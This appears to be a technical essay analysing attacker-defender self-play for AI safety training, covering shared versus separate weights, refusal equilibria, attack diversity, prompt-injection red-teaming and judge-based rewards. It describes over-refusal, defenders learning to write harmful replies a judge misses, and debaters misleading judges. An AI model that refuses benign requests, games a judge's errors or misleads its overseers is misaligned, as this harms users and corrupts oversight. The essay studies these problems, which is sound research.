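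Both averages start at 0, and each game moves them by opposite amounts, so one is always the negative of the other. One average per game would be enough, with its sign flipped for the second player. AlphaZero uses the same arrangement, with a neural network in place of the running average. It would not work for Self-RedTeam's complete reward, because the two sides' returns do not sum to zero.

Liu, Yu and colleagues compared their method, which uses a baseline, with plain policy-gradient training on raw returns. Without the baseline, the models' written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to nearly nothing within 100 to 200 steps, and their score on mathematics problems dropped from 35% to 12%. With the baseline, the reasoning stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters, and scores on general reasoning tests rose from 40% to 47%.

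The ablation therefore compares role-specific baselines with no baseline at all. The paper also states that role-specific baselines reduce noise more than a global baseline would, which the ablation does not test directly. This hardly matters for these games, because a global average over both roles would stay close to zero and so be nearly the same as no baseline.

The size of the effect is harder to explain, because removing 16% of the mean squared return seems too little to prevent a collapse. The roles may have been more unequal during training, and at a 90% win rate the baseline would remove 64%. Noise can also do lasting damage if it pushes a model into a habit, such as answering without reasoning, and the model then rarely tries anything else.

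Sharing a network between attacker and defender makes it easy to pool returns that should be kept separate. Two separate networks would also need baselines, but each would normally have its own. Normalizing by role corrects the pooling, but one role's update can still change the weights that the other role uses.

### What sharing does to one update

This calculation is an inference from the update rule, not a result from the papers. Let $V$ be the defender's expected payoff in a zero-sum game, so the attacker's is $-V$. Suppose each role has its own copy of the weights, and the two copies start out identical. Let $d$ be the gradient of $V$ with respect to the defender's copy and $a$ the gradient with respect to the attacker's copy. The defender's update moves its copy along $d$, and the attacker's update moves its copy along $-a$, because the attacker gains when $V$ falls. If the roles share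 one copy, both updates apply to the same weights, which move along the sum, $d - a$.

For a small step, and leaving out the step size, $V$ changes by

$$d\cdot d + a\cdot(-a) = |d|^2 - |a|^2$$

if the copies are separate. If the weights are shared, both roles move along $d-a$, and the change is

$$(d+a)\cdot(d-a) = |d|^2 - |a|^2$$

The two results are the same, so the score between the new attacker and the new defender does not reveal whether they share weights.

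The difference appears when one side stays frozen. Against the old attacker, a new defender gains $|d|^2$ with separate weights but only $d\cdot(d-a) = |d|^2 - d\cdot a$ with shared weights. Similarly, the new attacker's gain against the old defender falls from $|a|^2$ to $|a|^2 - d\cdot a$. Each role loses $d\cdot a$, and the two losses cancel when the new attacker plays the new defender.

Take a model with two parameters, where $d = (3, 0)$ and $a = (1, 2)$. The first parameter might be a general reluctance to write anything harmful. Raising it makes the defender refuse more harmful requests, and it also makes the attacker's requests tamer. Both effects increase $V$. The second parameter affects only the attacker. The gains are:

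| | Separate weights | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| New defender's gain against the old attacker | 9 | 6 |
| New attacker's gain against the old defender | 5 | 2 |
| Change in $V$ between the new versions | 4 | 4 |

The shared attacker has learned less than half as much, yet the self-play score is identical.

Sharing can also help. Suppose the first parameter represents knowledge of how people disguise harmful requests, which helps with both writing and recognizing them. Then $a$ might be $(-1, 2)$, and $d \cdot a$ is −3. The gains rise to 12 for the defender and 8 for the attacker, while the self-play score still changes by 4. Whether using one network is a handicap therefore depends on whether the two roles need mostly the same skills or opposite habits.

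A shared update can even make one role worse. Suppose one policy plays the museum game without knowing whether it is the thief or the guard, and enters or watches room A with probability 0.8. The guard would do better to choose A more often ($d = 2.2$) and the thief to choose B more often ($a = 0.2$). The shared step, 2.0, moves both towards A. Against the old guard, the thief would have gained 0.04 with its own policy, but now loses 0.4. A network that receives its role as an input can avoid this by using different weights for each role, which would make $d\cdot a$ zero. A language model's instructions provide such an input, but nothing forces the roles to use different weights.

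All of this holds for one small step. Over many steps, shared and separate weights diverge, so their self-play scores can too. But these scores are a poor measure of progress. In SPIRAL, a model in training won only 51% to 52% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier, both early and late in the run. Against an outside model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the network trained on all three games won an average of 59.5% across six games, up from 18.7% before training. A shared network can therefore become much stronger against other models, even if it loses some strength to interference.

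### The self-consistency argument

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that sharing weights does serious harm. In their account, a model that both attacks and defends only becomes consistent with itself. They say the attacker learns to avoid requests that the defender already handles, the updates for the two roles conflict, and training settles into a "stagnant middle ground" where both roles are weak.

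They write the two objectives as

$$J_D(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r], \qquad J_A(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[-r]$$

where $r$ is the defender's reward and both averages are over attacks and answers from the same model $\pi_\theta$. As functions of $\theta$, these are exact negatives. Their full gradients would always add up to zero, and the model would never learn anything. The formula that La Malfa and colleagues give for the combined update is different:

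$$\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_D\mid y_A) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_A)\big)\big]$$

Here $y_A$ is the attack and $y_D$ is the answer. The expression is $d - a$, the update that shared training uses. In this update, each role's reward changes only the text written in that role. This update does not follow from the objectives as written, because each objective would also need a term for the opponent's text.

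The same problem affects their main step. They show that a defender update changes the attacker's objective by the inner product of $\nabla J_A$ and $\nabla J_D$, and say that when these gradients are aligned, improving the defender also improves the attacker. But the two gradients are exact opposites, so they can never be aligned. The step makes sense if it uses the gradients for each role's own text instead. A defender update along $d$ then changes the attacker's payoff against the old defender by $-d\cdot a$, which is the interference term from the calculation above. This term can have either sign, so the argument shows that sharing can weaken the attacker, but not that it must.

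La Malfa and colleagues also describe how the update makes the defender's answer more likely and the attack less likely when the defender resists, and does the reverse when the attack succeeds. But two separate networks would do the same, because an attacker should drop attacks that fail and a defender should stop giving answers that lose. Sharing a network adds only the side effects that training one role has on the other.

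They also suggest that the roles might implicitly coordinate or collude. The rewards alone give no reason to expect this, because the update doesn't credit either role for raising the other's payoff, as it would if both trained on a joint reward. The roles may still interfere with each other, which could weaken the attacker without any collusion.

### Separate adapters

La Malfa and colleagues propose freezing the shared network and using low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to train a separate *adapter*, a small set of additional weights, for each role. A defender update then cannot change the attacker's adapter, so the interference term disappears. The largest adapter adds 250 million parameters to the 14B model, or about 2%, so separating the roles takes little extra memory. According to La Malfa and colleagues, another system, MAGIC, instead updates a full set of weights for each role.

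They compared their method with Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5 models. Each cell gives the rate of harmful answers for the untrained model, the model with shared weights and the model with separate adapters:

| Model | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 94.9% / 88.5% / 72.1% | 67.7% / 60.3% / 32.0% | 24.1% / 15.6% / 8.8% |
| 7B | 89.7% / 72.6% / 75.6% | 61.3% / 42.3% / 38.3% | 23.4% / 15.6% / 15.6% |
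| 14B | 84.5% / 66.1% / 70.6% | 64.7% / 46.7% / 44.6% | 11.9% / 5.6% / 9.3% |

The advantage of separate adapters disappears as the models grow. La Malfa and colleagues report seven measures of how the models handle harmful requests. At 3B, separate adapters do better on all seven. At 7B, each method does better on three and they tie on one. At 14B, shared weights do better on five, though some of the margins are small. On undisguised harmful requests, the 14B model with separate adapters does slightly worse than the untrained model (2.2% versus 1.7% harmful answers). The abstract's claim of consistent improvements over shared self-play doesn't fit these results.

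One possible reason is that a larger network has more room to keep the roles apart, so that they interfere less. But the methods being compared differ in more than how much they share. Self-RedTeam updates every weight, while the adapters leave the original weights unchanged. Updating every weight may be riskier for a small model. The 3B model's average score on reasoning and mathematics tests fell from 74.5% to 67.1% with Self-RedTeam, but only to 73.8% with adapters. The learning rates also differ, and La Malfa and colleagues give the defender a rate three times as high as the attacker's.

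Scores from the two papers are not comparable either. La Malfa and colleagues measure 46.7% harmful answers on DAN for the 14B Self-RedTeam model, and Liu and colleagues measure 10.6%. The untrained model also scores 64.7% in one paper and 21.7% in the other, so the difference must come at least partly from how each group ran the test.

### Attacks on outside opponents

Self-play scores can hide interference, so tests against other opponents are more informative. La Malfa and colleagues gave the 3B and 7B attackers 100 harmful requests to disguise. They then sent the results to the untrained model and to the other method's defender, with GPT-5.4 judging whether the answer gave substantial harmful help:

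| Attacker | Defender | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Untrained model | 18% | 9% |
| Separate adapters | Untrained model | 35% | 24% |
| Shared weights | Separate adapters | 6% | 6% |
| Separate adapters | Shared weights | 17% | 18% |

Both attackers face the same untrained model, so the top two rows compare their attacking strength fairly. Separate adapters roughly double the success rate or more, which is too large a difference to be chance with 100 requests. The calculation predicts this difference if $d \cdot a$ is positive, and it is the best evidence that sharing weakens the attacker.

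It still isn't proof, because the attackers differ in other ways. Those with separate adapters wrote much longer requests than the shared attackers, averaging 233 tokens against 59 with the 3B model and 251 against 90 with the 7B model. In an analysis of the attacks that La Malfa and colleagues include, GPT-5.4 attributes part of the 3B gap to the shared attacker often writing notes about how to improve a request instead of the request itself. Full fine-tuning of a small model could cause this even if the model only ever played one role.

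La Malfa and colleagues conclude from the bottom two rows that the shared defender is "markedly more permissive". But those rows differ in both attacker and defender, and the attackers are known to differ in strength. A rough correction is to measure how much each defender reduces the same attacker's success rate compared with the untrained model. At 3B, the defender with its own adapter cuts the shared attacker's rate from 18% to 6%, a reduction of two thirds. The shared defender cuts the stronger attacker's rate from 35% to 17%, a reduction of about half. At 7B, the reductions are a third for the defender with its own adapter and a quarter for the shared defender. The shared defenders look somewhat weaker, but most of the difference in the bottom rows comes from the attackers.

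There was no such test at 14B, the size at which sharing did best on the benchmarks. Some training runs with separate adapters collapsed, and the model produced only strings of exclamation marks.

### How much do the roles conflict?

*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) measured the conflict directly. The paper studies *mosaic attacks*, in which an attacker splits a harmful request into several harmless-looking questions and asks them over a conversation. Two of Self-RedTeam's designers, Mickel Liu and Natasha Jaques, co-wrote the paper, which uses separate adapters.

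Its theorem on role separation shows that a sufficiently small defender update improves the defender against the current attacker, and that simultaneous updates to two adapters never change the same parameter. In the notation used above, the defender keeps its full gain of $|d|^2$. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues note that the roles still influence each other through the conversations they produce, and that the theorem does not imply that training converges or that the defender becomes safe.

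An untrained model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, played both roles in 500 conversations, half of them with harmful goals. The measurement for each conversation was the cosine of the angle between the updates that the two roles would make to the shared weights. A cosine of −1 means the updates point in exactly opposite directions, and 0 means they are unrelated. With harmful goals, the average cosine was −0.010, and 66% of the conversations had a negative value, compared with about half if the updates were unrelated.

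The attacker's update points along $-a$, so a negative cosine means that $d\cdot a$ is positive and the roles interfere. The effect is systematic but small. If both updates have the same length, a cosine of −0.010 reduces each role's gain by about 1%. In the two-parameter example, the cosine was about −0.45, and the roles lost 33% and 60% of their gains.

The true harm from sharing could be larger or smaller. An update from one conversation is mostly noise, which pulls the cosine towards zero, so updates averaged over a large batch might conflict more. But an attack and its answer are about the same topic and receive opposite rewards. This creates some conflict within each conversation that might fade when the program averages over many topics. The paper did not train a model with shared weights, so the measurement doesn't show how the conflict develops during training or how much it harms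 the final model.

With separate adapters, both roles improved against untrained opponents. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues tested every combination on 1,040 harmful goals, using an attacker that adjusts its approach over three turns. These are the rates of successful attacks:

| | Untrained defender | Trained defender |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 18.6% | 8.2% |
| Trained attacker | 23.5% | 10.9% |

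The top right and bottom left cells show that training improved both roles. The defender improved more, so the attack success rate fell from 18.6% with both roles untrained to 10.9% with both trained. The defender also became more cautious in general, refusing 7.4% of harmless requests instead of 2.1%. The training data included 475 of the 1,040 goals, and on the benchmark that did not overlap with it, the attacker's gains were not statistically significant.

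These results show that separate adapters work, but not that a shared adapter would have done worse. A cleaner test would compare one adapter trained for both roles with two separate adapters, using the same frozen model, rewards, learning rates and amount of play. The single adapter could have as many parameters as the other two combined, so that any difference would come from sharing rather than size. Each attacker and defender would then have to face the same outside opponents, because playing a model's attacker against its own defender can't show how much training for one role has weakened the other.

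## Why does attacker-defender training settle on useless behaviour?

Attacker-defender training often settles on useless behaviour, whether or not the two roles share weights, because the usual rewards can be as high for that behaviour as for the intended one. A chatbot that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, and an attacker that has found one reliable trick has no incentive to look for another. Neither outcome meets the designer's aim of a helpful model that resists many kinds of attack.

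### The safety theorem

Liu and colleagues justify Self-RedTeam with a theorem about where training would ideally end. The attacker sends a prompt, the defender replies, and a reward model scores the reply between −1 and 1. An unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe one scores at least 0. The attacker gets the negative of the defender's score. According to the theorem, if the two policies form a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to any prompt scores at least 0, even if the attacker never sends that prompt.

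The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at an equilibrium the defender would answer some prompt unsafely. The attacker could then hold the defender to −1, the lowest possible score, by sending that prompt every time. Since the attacker cannot gain by switching at an equilibrium, the defender must already be scoring −1. But then the defender could score higher by refusing everything, so the two policies were not in equilibrium.

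This works only if refusing earns at least 0. Liu and colleagues assume it earns exactly 0, because a refusal is safe but unhelpful, and most reward models used in safety training score both safety and helpfulness.

Liu and colleagues also limit the theorem's scope. It describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training will reach one, and "safe" means safe according to the reward model. It also covers only the zero-sum part of the reward and treats the other parts as constraints. For example, the attacker must remain able to write harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse them. They say that the theorem applies unchanged under these constraints, but both steps of the proof break them: one uses an attacker that always sends the same harmful prompt, and the other uses a defender that refuses everything, including harmless prompts. A repaired proof could have the attacker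 send that prompt only when its seed is harmful, and have the defender refuse only harmful prompts, but it would need to assume that the defender can tell which prompts are harmful.

### Always refusing is also an equilibrium

The theorem guarantees a score of at least 0, and a refusal scores 0. La Malfa and colleagues point out that a defender that refuses everything can therefore be part of an equilibrium. Suppose an unsafe answer scores −1, a refusal 0 and a helpful answer to a benign prompt +1. The average scores are then:

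| Defender | Only malicious prompts | Half malicious, half benign |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 |
| Answers everything | −1 | 0 |
| Refuses only malicious prompts | 0 | 0.5 |

If the attacker sends only malicious prompts, refusing everything is a best response for the defender. The attacker can't gain by changing its prompts either, because no prompt can push this defender's score below 0. The discerning defender in the last row is also in equilibrium with the same attacker, at the same score, so the reward doesn't favor either defender during training.

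La Malfa and colleagues' always-refuse equilibrium requires an attacker against which no defender can average more than 0. If some of the prompts were benign, the defender would gain by answering them. But the attacker loses a point for every helpful answer, so unless it is made to send benign prompts, it drops them, and the defender loses the prompts that would teach it to be helpful.

A stricter concept from game theory, the *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, would rule out the useless defender in this simple game. It requires the defender to give the best reply to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends, and the best reply to a benign prompt is a helpful answer. Training does not enforce this, because it updates the defender only on the prompts the defender receives.

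*Reflections and Fragments*, the October 2026 paper on multi-turn attacks, proves a similar result for whole conversations. Its defender scores −1 if a malicious conversation ends in harm and 0 otherwise. If refusing at every turn never causes harm, a defender that always refuses gets the maximum score and is in equilibrium with every attacker. The result needs no condition on the attacker because this game never rewards helpfulness.

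Training need not end in constant refusal. But a model that learns to refuse malicious prompts may also start to refuse benign ones, and a game with only malicious prompts does nothing to correct this. Over-refusal is also hard to reverse. If a model refuses 99% of the time, eight attempts at a benign prompt include an answer only about 8% of the time. Without an answer to compare with the refusals, the model can't learn that answering earns more reward. The attacker also stops learning, because all its attacks fail equally.

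### Rewarding helpful answers

The obvious remedy is to include benign prompts and prevent the attacker from removing them. Self-RedTeam does this by including harmless seed prompts and rewarding the attacker for preserving a seed's intent. Liu and colleagues also send half of the harmful seeds and half of the harmless seeds to the defender without rewriting them.

Their reward for refusing the right prompts helps as well. Suppose this reward and the one for harmless answers are each +1 or -1, and half the prompts are harmful. A defender that refuses everything then averages 1, one that answers everything averages 0, and one that refuses only the harmful prompts averages 2. The attacker gets the opposite of these scores, so it now gains when the defender refuses a harmless prompt and has a reason to write harmless prompts that look suspicious.

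Harmless prompts are less useful if the defender can easily tell them from attacks. With the scores of −1, 0 and +1, answering a prompt that has probability $h$ of being harmful, given how it looks, scores an average of $(1-h) - h = 1 - 2h$, so the defender should answer if $h$ is below one half. Even if half of all prompts are benign, the defender does best to refuse every strangely worded prompt if 80% of those are malicious. If an unsafe answer scored −4 instead of −1, the defender should refuse any prompt with more than a 20% chance of being harmful.

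The results for Llama-3.1-8B fit this calculation. The table shows how many harmless requests the model answered in two tests. The WildJailbreak requests imitate the style of an attack, while XSTest contains direct questions that only sound unsafe.

| Training | WildJailbreak | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original safety training | 98.4% | 92.4% |
| Defender against fixed attacks | 95.2% | 98.4% |
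| Self-play | 85.2% | 96.7% |
| Self-play without hidden reasoning | 52.8% | 98.5% |
| Self-play with ordinary conversations mixed in | 93.6% | 94.9% |

Without written reasoning, the model learned to refuse requests based on their style. It refused almost half the harmless requests that resembled attacks, yet answered nearly all the direct questions. Reasoning before the answer reduced the problem, and so did the ordinary conversations. The Qwen models were less affected, answering 99% of the WildJailbreak requests before the full training and 97% to 98% after it.

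*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim et al., 2026) trains two separate models and adds harmless requests to keep the defender from refusing everything. A judge model scores the defender's answers to these requests for relevance and detail. But the attacker disguises only the harmful requests, so a defender could earn a high reward by refusing anything that looks disguised. The helpfulness score stayed high during training, but it measures only answers to undisguised requests.

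### Which added rewards change the equilibria?

Adding a reward that depends only on the opponent's behaviour doesn't change a player's best response, because the player receives the same amount whichever action it picks. For example, giving the defender a point for every malicious prompt it receives would raise the value of refusing and of answering by the same amount, so all the equilibria would remain.

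A refusal penalty depends on the defender's own reply, so it can change the best response, as intended. But it can also lead an unsure defender to answer prompts that are more likely harmful than not. With a penalty of 0.2 for every refusal, the defender should answer whenever $1 - 2h$ is above −0.2, or whenever $h$ is below 60%. Penalizing only refusals of harmless prompts raises the threshold less, to about 55%.

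Rewards for partial progress need similar care. In *Reflections and Fragments*, a judge scores how far each turn advances a harmful goal, because a single verdict at the end gives the attacker little to learn from. Suppose this score rises from 0 to 0.3 and then to 0.7. A designer could give the attacker rewards of 0.3 and 0.4 for the two increases, then deduct 0.7 when the conversation ends. Without discounting, the rewards and the deduction always add up to zero, so they guide learning without changing which strategy is best. Without the deduction, the attacker may settle for conversations that come close to the goal but never reach it.

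*Reflections and Fragments* also proposes a different objective: choose the most helpful defender among those that never fail. This can require a long memory. An innocent-looking question may complete a harmful plan in one conversation and be harmless in another, so a defender that sees only the latest message must refuse it in both cases to avoid ever failing. The paper proves that remembering a fixed number of recent messages is not enough in general, because the message that reveals the plan may have come earlier.

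An imperfect monitor creates pressure towards refusal even with a full memory. If it misses a dangerous turn with probability $\delta$, the paper's bound on the chance of failure over $N$ turns is $N\delta$. Guaranteeing a failure rate below 1% over 20 turns therefore requires a monitor that misses at most one dangerous turn in 2,000. False alarms do not build up in this way. If the monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless turns, the defender keeps at least 95% of its helpfulness, assuming that each turn's contribution adds to the total. A cautious designer would therefore accept many false alarms to avoid a few misses in long conversations.

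### Attackers that repeat one trick

The attacker's typical failure is to use the same attack for everything, like the museum thief who always enters room A when the guard chooses a room by coin toss. Against a fixed defender, mixing in a less successful attack only lowers the attacker's average reward.

In the earlier comparison of attackers trained against a fixed defender and through self-play, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify about 250 attacks from late in each attacker's training using a list of 35 known tactics. The attacker trained against the fixed defender mostly wrapped its requests in detailed stories. They measured variety as $2^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the tactic distribution in bits. This equals the number of tactics if the attacker uses all of them equally often. It was 1.9 with the fixed defender and 4.6 with self-play.

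The attacker with the fixed opponent also came to preserve the intent of its seeds less often, only about 60% of the time. Self-play was clearly better, but five of the 35 tactics still accounted for 99% of the attacks.

Training against an opponent that adapts does not always keep an attacker's behaviour varied. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained only the attacker, against GPT-4.1, moving from single prompts to conversations, so that the defender would not dominate at the start of joint training. They then trained attackers with 7 and 14 billion parameters together with a separate 7-billion-parameter defender, freezing one side while the other learned and switching every few steps. The attackers still lost variety over training, and two recent techniques for preserving variety did not solve the problem.

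The learning method, GRPO, helps explain why. GRPO samples several attempts at the same goal and compares each result with the group's average. Suppose an attacker makes eight attempts, four in each of two styles. The first style succeeds three times and the second twice, so the average success rate is 0.625. After dividing by the standard deviation, the first style has an average advantage of +0.26 and the second −0.26. Training therefore makes the second style rarer even though it works half the time, which gives the attacker fewer chances to discover that the defender has learned to resist the first style but not the second.

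### Training against many defenders

GPT-Red is OpenAI's attacker for finding *prompt injections*, which are instructions planted in a conversation or in material a model reads while working, such as a web page. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained it alongside a varied group of separate defender models. In each round, the program picks a task and a defender. The attacker may typically change one tool result or a few unprotected files. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version, and the program rejects versions that break the rules. The attacker earns a reward for a successful attack, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task. Requiring the defender to complete the task also discourages it from refusing everything.

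In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Attackers trained against a defender that did not learn were also prone to this, and they did well against their own opponent but worse against others. Wallace and colleagues give no figures for either result. Adding defenders with different strengths gave the attacker an incentive to look for each one's weakness.

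To check this, they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tested each attack on the other eight defenders. Successful attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned more than one method of attack. Differences in the defenders' overall strength could explain part of this result, since an attack that beats a weak defender may fail against a strong one.

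GPT-Red's training also shows little sign of the attacker forgetting what it learned. In a smaller controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues tested attackers from several stages of training against defenders from earlier and later stages. The later attackers were almost always better against all of these defenders. Attackers that adapted only to the latest defender would have become somewhat weaker against older ones.

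OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red's help. In tests on strong attacks and types of task it had not trained on, GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks, depending on the test. When GPT-Red made new attacks on it in the scenarios of a 2025 prompt-injection competition, fewer than 4% succeeded. The training run used about as much computing power as OpenAI's main reinforcement learning runs for recent models, so smaller projects may not benefit as much from adding defenders.

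### Coverage and replay in DACE

*DACE*, a November paper by Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), addresses both the attacker's lack of variety and the defender's forgetting. When the attacker switches to a new trick, the defender trains on it and may lose its resistance to older ones. DACE again uses separate models that take turns learning.

Yu and colleagues sort attacks into a grid of 120 cells, with 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles. They measure variety by the entropy of the attacks over the cells, divided by its maximum, so an even spread scores 1. *Strategy collapse* means this ratio has fallen below a chosen threshold. By the same kind of measure, the tactics in Self-RedTeam score 0.43 with self-play and 0.18 with the fixed defender.

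Some earlier methods reward attacks for being worded differently, which an attacker can exploit by rephrasing the same trick. DACE instead rewards an attack for filling a rare cell. The program keeps an archive of successful attacks and calculates

$$R_{\text{div}}(x) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{increase in entropy from adding } x}{\text{largest possible increase from one attack}}\right)$$

If an archive has three cells containing six, three and one attacks, a new attack earns a reward of 0 in the cell with six, 0.19 in the cell with three, and 1 in the cell with one. A successful attack receives the full reward and a failed one receives half. Without the denominator, the reward would shrink as the archive grew, because each new attack would change the entropy less.

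The program relies on the attacker to label its own attacks by cell, so the attacker could earn the reward by mislabelling a familiar attack. Yu and colleagues try to limit this by first training the attacker on correctly labelled examples and auditing its labels afterwards.

For the defender, they define forgetting between steps $t_0$ and $t$ as

$$F(t_0,t) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{H}_{t_0}}\big[\mathrm{ASR}_t(x) - \mathrm{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big]$$

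where $\mathcal{H}_{t_0}$ is the set of attacks that succeeded at step $t_0$ and $\mathrm{ASR}_t(x)$ is the success rate of attack $x$ against the defender at step $t$. A value above some tolerance counts as forgetting.

This definition can miss cases that most people would call forgetting. Suppose an attack works 80% of the time at step 100, 10% at step 200 after the defender has trained on it, and 60% at step 300. The defender has lost most of what it learned, but $F(100, 300)$ is −20 percentage points. Comparing step 300 with the defender's best earlier performance would show a loss of 50 points.

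To prevent forgetting, DACE mixes old attacks from the archive into the defender's training. Each stored attack has a count of successes $s$ and failures $f$, and its estimated threat is $(1+s)/(2+s+f)$. A new entry starts with one success, so its estimate is 2/3. Both counts shrink a little every round, so old evidence matters less. To choose which attacks to replay, DACE draws a random value from each entry's range of plausible threat levels and picks the entries with the highest values. It replays attacks known to be dangerous often and uncertain ones occasionally.

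The program deletes an attack if its estimate falls below 0.45 and it has more than two results. If we ignore the shrinking, one failure lowers a new entry's estimate to 0.5 and a second lowers it to 0.4, at which point the program deletes it. A defender that later forgot this attack would meet it again in training only if the attacker rediscovered it.

Yu and colleagues report that DACE used a broader range of strategies than earlier attacker-defender methods and improved resistance to unfamiliar attacks without reducing general ability. DACE rewards the defender for answering harmless prompts and penalizes it for refusing them, much as Self-RedTeam does. DACE's attacker succeeds if it provokes a needless refusal.

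### How much of this comes from sharing weights?

The reward and the narrow range of opponents seem to explain most of the useless behaviour. The always-refuse equilibrium does not depend on whether the players share a model, and GPT-Red's early runs and Bullwinkel and colleagues' attackers lost variety even though the attacker and defender were separate models. Sharing a model could still make these problems worse if the two roles interfere with each other.

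La Malfa and colleagues blame sharing weights for needless refusals, but their results are weak evidence for this. On XSTest's 250 harmless questions, their 3B model answered 96.0% before training, 93.2% after training with shared weights and 95.2% after training with separate adapters, a difference of five questions between the two methods. At 7B, the model with separate adapters answered one fewer question than the one with shared weights in the main results (88.4% versus 88.8%), though another table gives 91.5% for separate adapters. At 14B, the two methods tied in the main results.

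Separate adapters did not prevent needless refusals in *Reflections and Fragments* either. On the WildJailbreak test, the defender's refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 1.4% to 6.7% for a Qwen model and from 0.1% to 10.6% for a Gemma model.

Separating the roles also seems to have only a modest effect on the variety of attacks. La Malfa and colleagues measured how much the wording of different attacks overlapped, with lower numbers meaning more variety. Separate adapters reduced the overlap from 0.79 to 0.71 at 3B, from 0.67 to 0.65 at 7B and from 0.55 to 0.50 at 14B. With shared weights, moving from the 3B to the 14B model reduced it much more than separate adapters did at any size. Similarity in meaning showed no consistent pattern. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the attacker that shared weights with an adapting defender was more varied than the one that faced a fixed defender,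 so a changing opponent more than made up for any harm from sharing.

The clearest possible harm from sharing weights is that the attacker refuses to attack. Liu and colleagues found that their Llama attacker refused 25% of the time when asked to rewrite a prompt, and they suggest that the shared weights pass the defender's caution to the attacker. But the Qwen attackers, which also shared weights with their defenders, refused at most 0.11% of the time. A Llama model with its original safety training removed refused 7% of the time. Yu and colleagues also note that ordinary chat models tend to refuse the attacker's role before any joint training, so they first train their separate attacker on examples. The original safety training therefore explains at least part of Llama's refusals. Sharing weights may help the refusals persist, but Liu and colleagues do not report how often a Llama attacker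 refuses when it trains alone.

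## Whose interests does a shared judge represent in AI oversight?

Most of the attacker-defender systems described so far rely on a judge, usually another language model, to decide who won. Liu and colleagues, for example, reward both of Self-RedTeam's roles according to one classifier's verdicts. The attacker and defender earn rewards for opposite verdicts, but the developer wants safe and helpful replies. Neither player earns anything for such replies unless the judge classifies them that way.

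### Replies that the judge gets wrong

Suppose the defender writes 100 harmful replies, and the judge passes 20 of them as safe. The defender earns +1 for every reply that the judge calls safe and −1 for every reply that it calls harmful, and the attacker earns the opposite:

| Judge's verdict | Number of replies | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | −1 | +1 | Harmful |
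| Safe | 20 | +1 | −1 | Harmful |

The defender averages −0.6. With this average as the baseline, each of the 20 harmful replies that the judge misses has an advantage of +1.6 and each of the 80 that it catches has −0.4, so the defender learns to write more of the replies that the judge misses. The attacker's advantages have the opposite signs, so it learns to avoid the prompts that led to those replies. If the defender comes to write only such replies, its total score rises from −60 to +100, although all 100 replies are still harmful. The defender might learn to refuse instead, since a refusal also earns +1, but the reward doesn't favour either outcome.

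Judges also make the opposite mistake and call some safe replies harmful. The attacker earns +1 for each of these and learns to provoke more of them. Training therefore pushes each player towards the judge's errors that benefit it. The attacker would score higher if somebody corrected the judge's mistake about the 20 replies, but it can't get the mistake corrected because it writes only the prompt and sends the judge nothing afterwards.

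A critic trained on these rewards predicts the judge's verdicts, so even a perfectly accurate one may give the developer no information about harm. Both sides also shared KataGo's error about rings of stones, but the eventual capture showed that the estimate was wrong. When a judge's verdict is the final result, nothing later in the game can correct it.

### Letting the opponent speak to the judge

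*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training agents by self-play on a zero-sum debate game. Two agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a person then judges which of them gave the more truthful and useful information. Each agent can point out the other's mistakes to the judge. In OpenAI's example, one agent recommends Alaska for a vacation. It is hard to tell whether Alaska is the best choice, but a second agent can dispute specific claims, and the debate can narrow to a point simple enough for a person to check.

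According to Quanta Magazine, Irving compared debate between two similar copies of one model to self-play in games. As in chess, one value function is enough for both sides. Language models were too weak at the time, so Irving and two colleagues worked on conceptual arguments and a toy experiment.

Whether this helps the overseer depends on how the judge responds to good and bad arguments. Suppose a proposer answers a question and a critic may attack the answer. The proposer's incentive to be right is the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers. With made-up numbers:

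| | Judge accepts correct answers | Judge accepts wrong answers | Proposer's gain from being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Critic points out real errors | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Critic also attacks correct answers | 30% | 20% | 10 points |

If half the answers are correct, an honest critic wins 50% of the debates and a bluffing critic wins 75%. The critic therefore gains by misleading the judge, even though this weakens the proposer's incentive to answer correctly. Some of that incentive can remain, so the proposer may improve while the judge becomes less accurate.

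### Training debaters

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained a model to debate questions about short stories. The judge saw only the passages that the debaters quoted. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael reports that judges became more accurate as the debaters became stronger. This did not happen with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Debate may help partly because the debaters can reveal evidence hidden from the judge.

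Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, give the judge the whole problem. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts provide the reward, and reward hacking means exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well. One round goes as follows:

1. The model, as "Alice", solves a competition-style mathematics problem. The judge and the opponent see its solution but not its private reasoning.
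2. The same model, as "Bob", reads the solution and writes a short critique.
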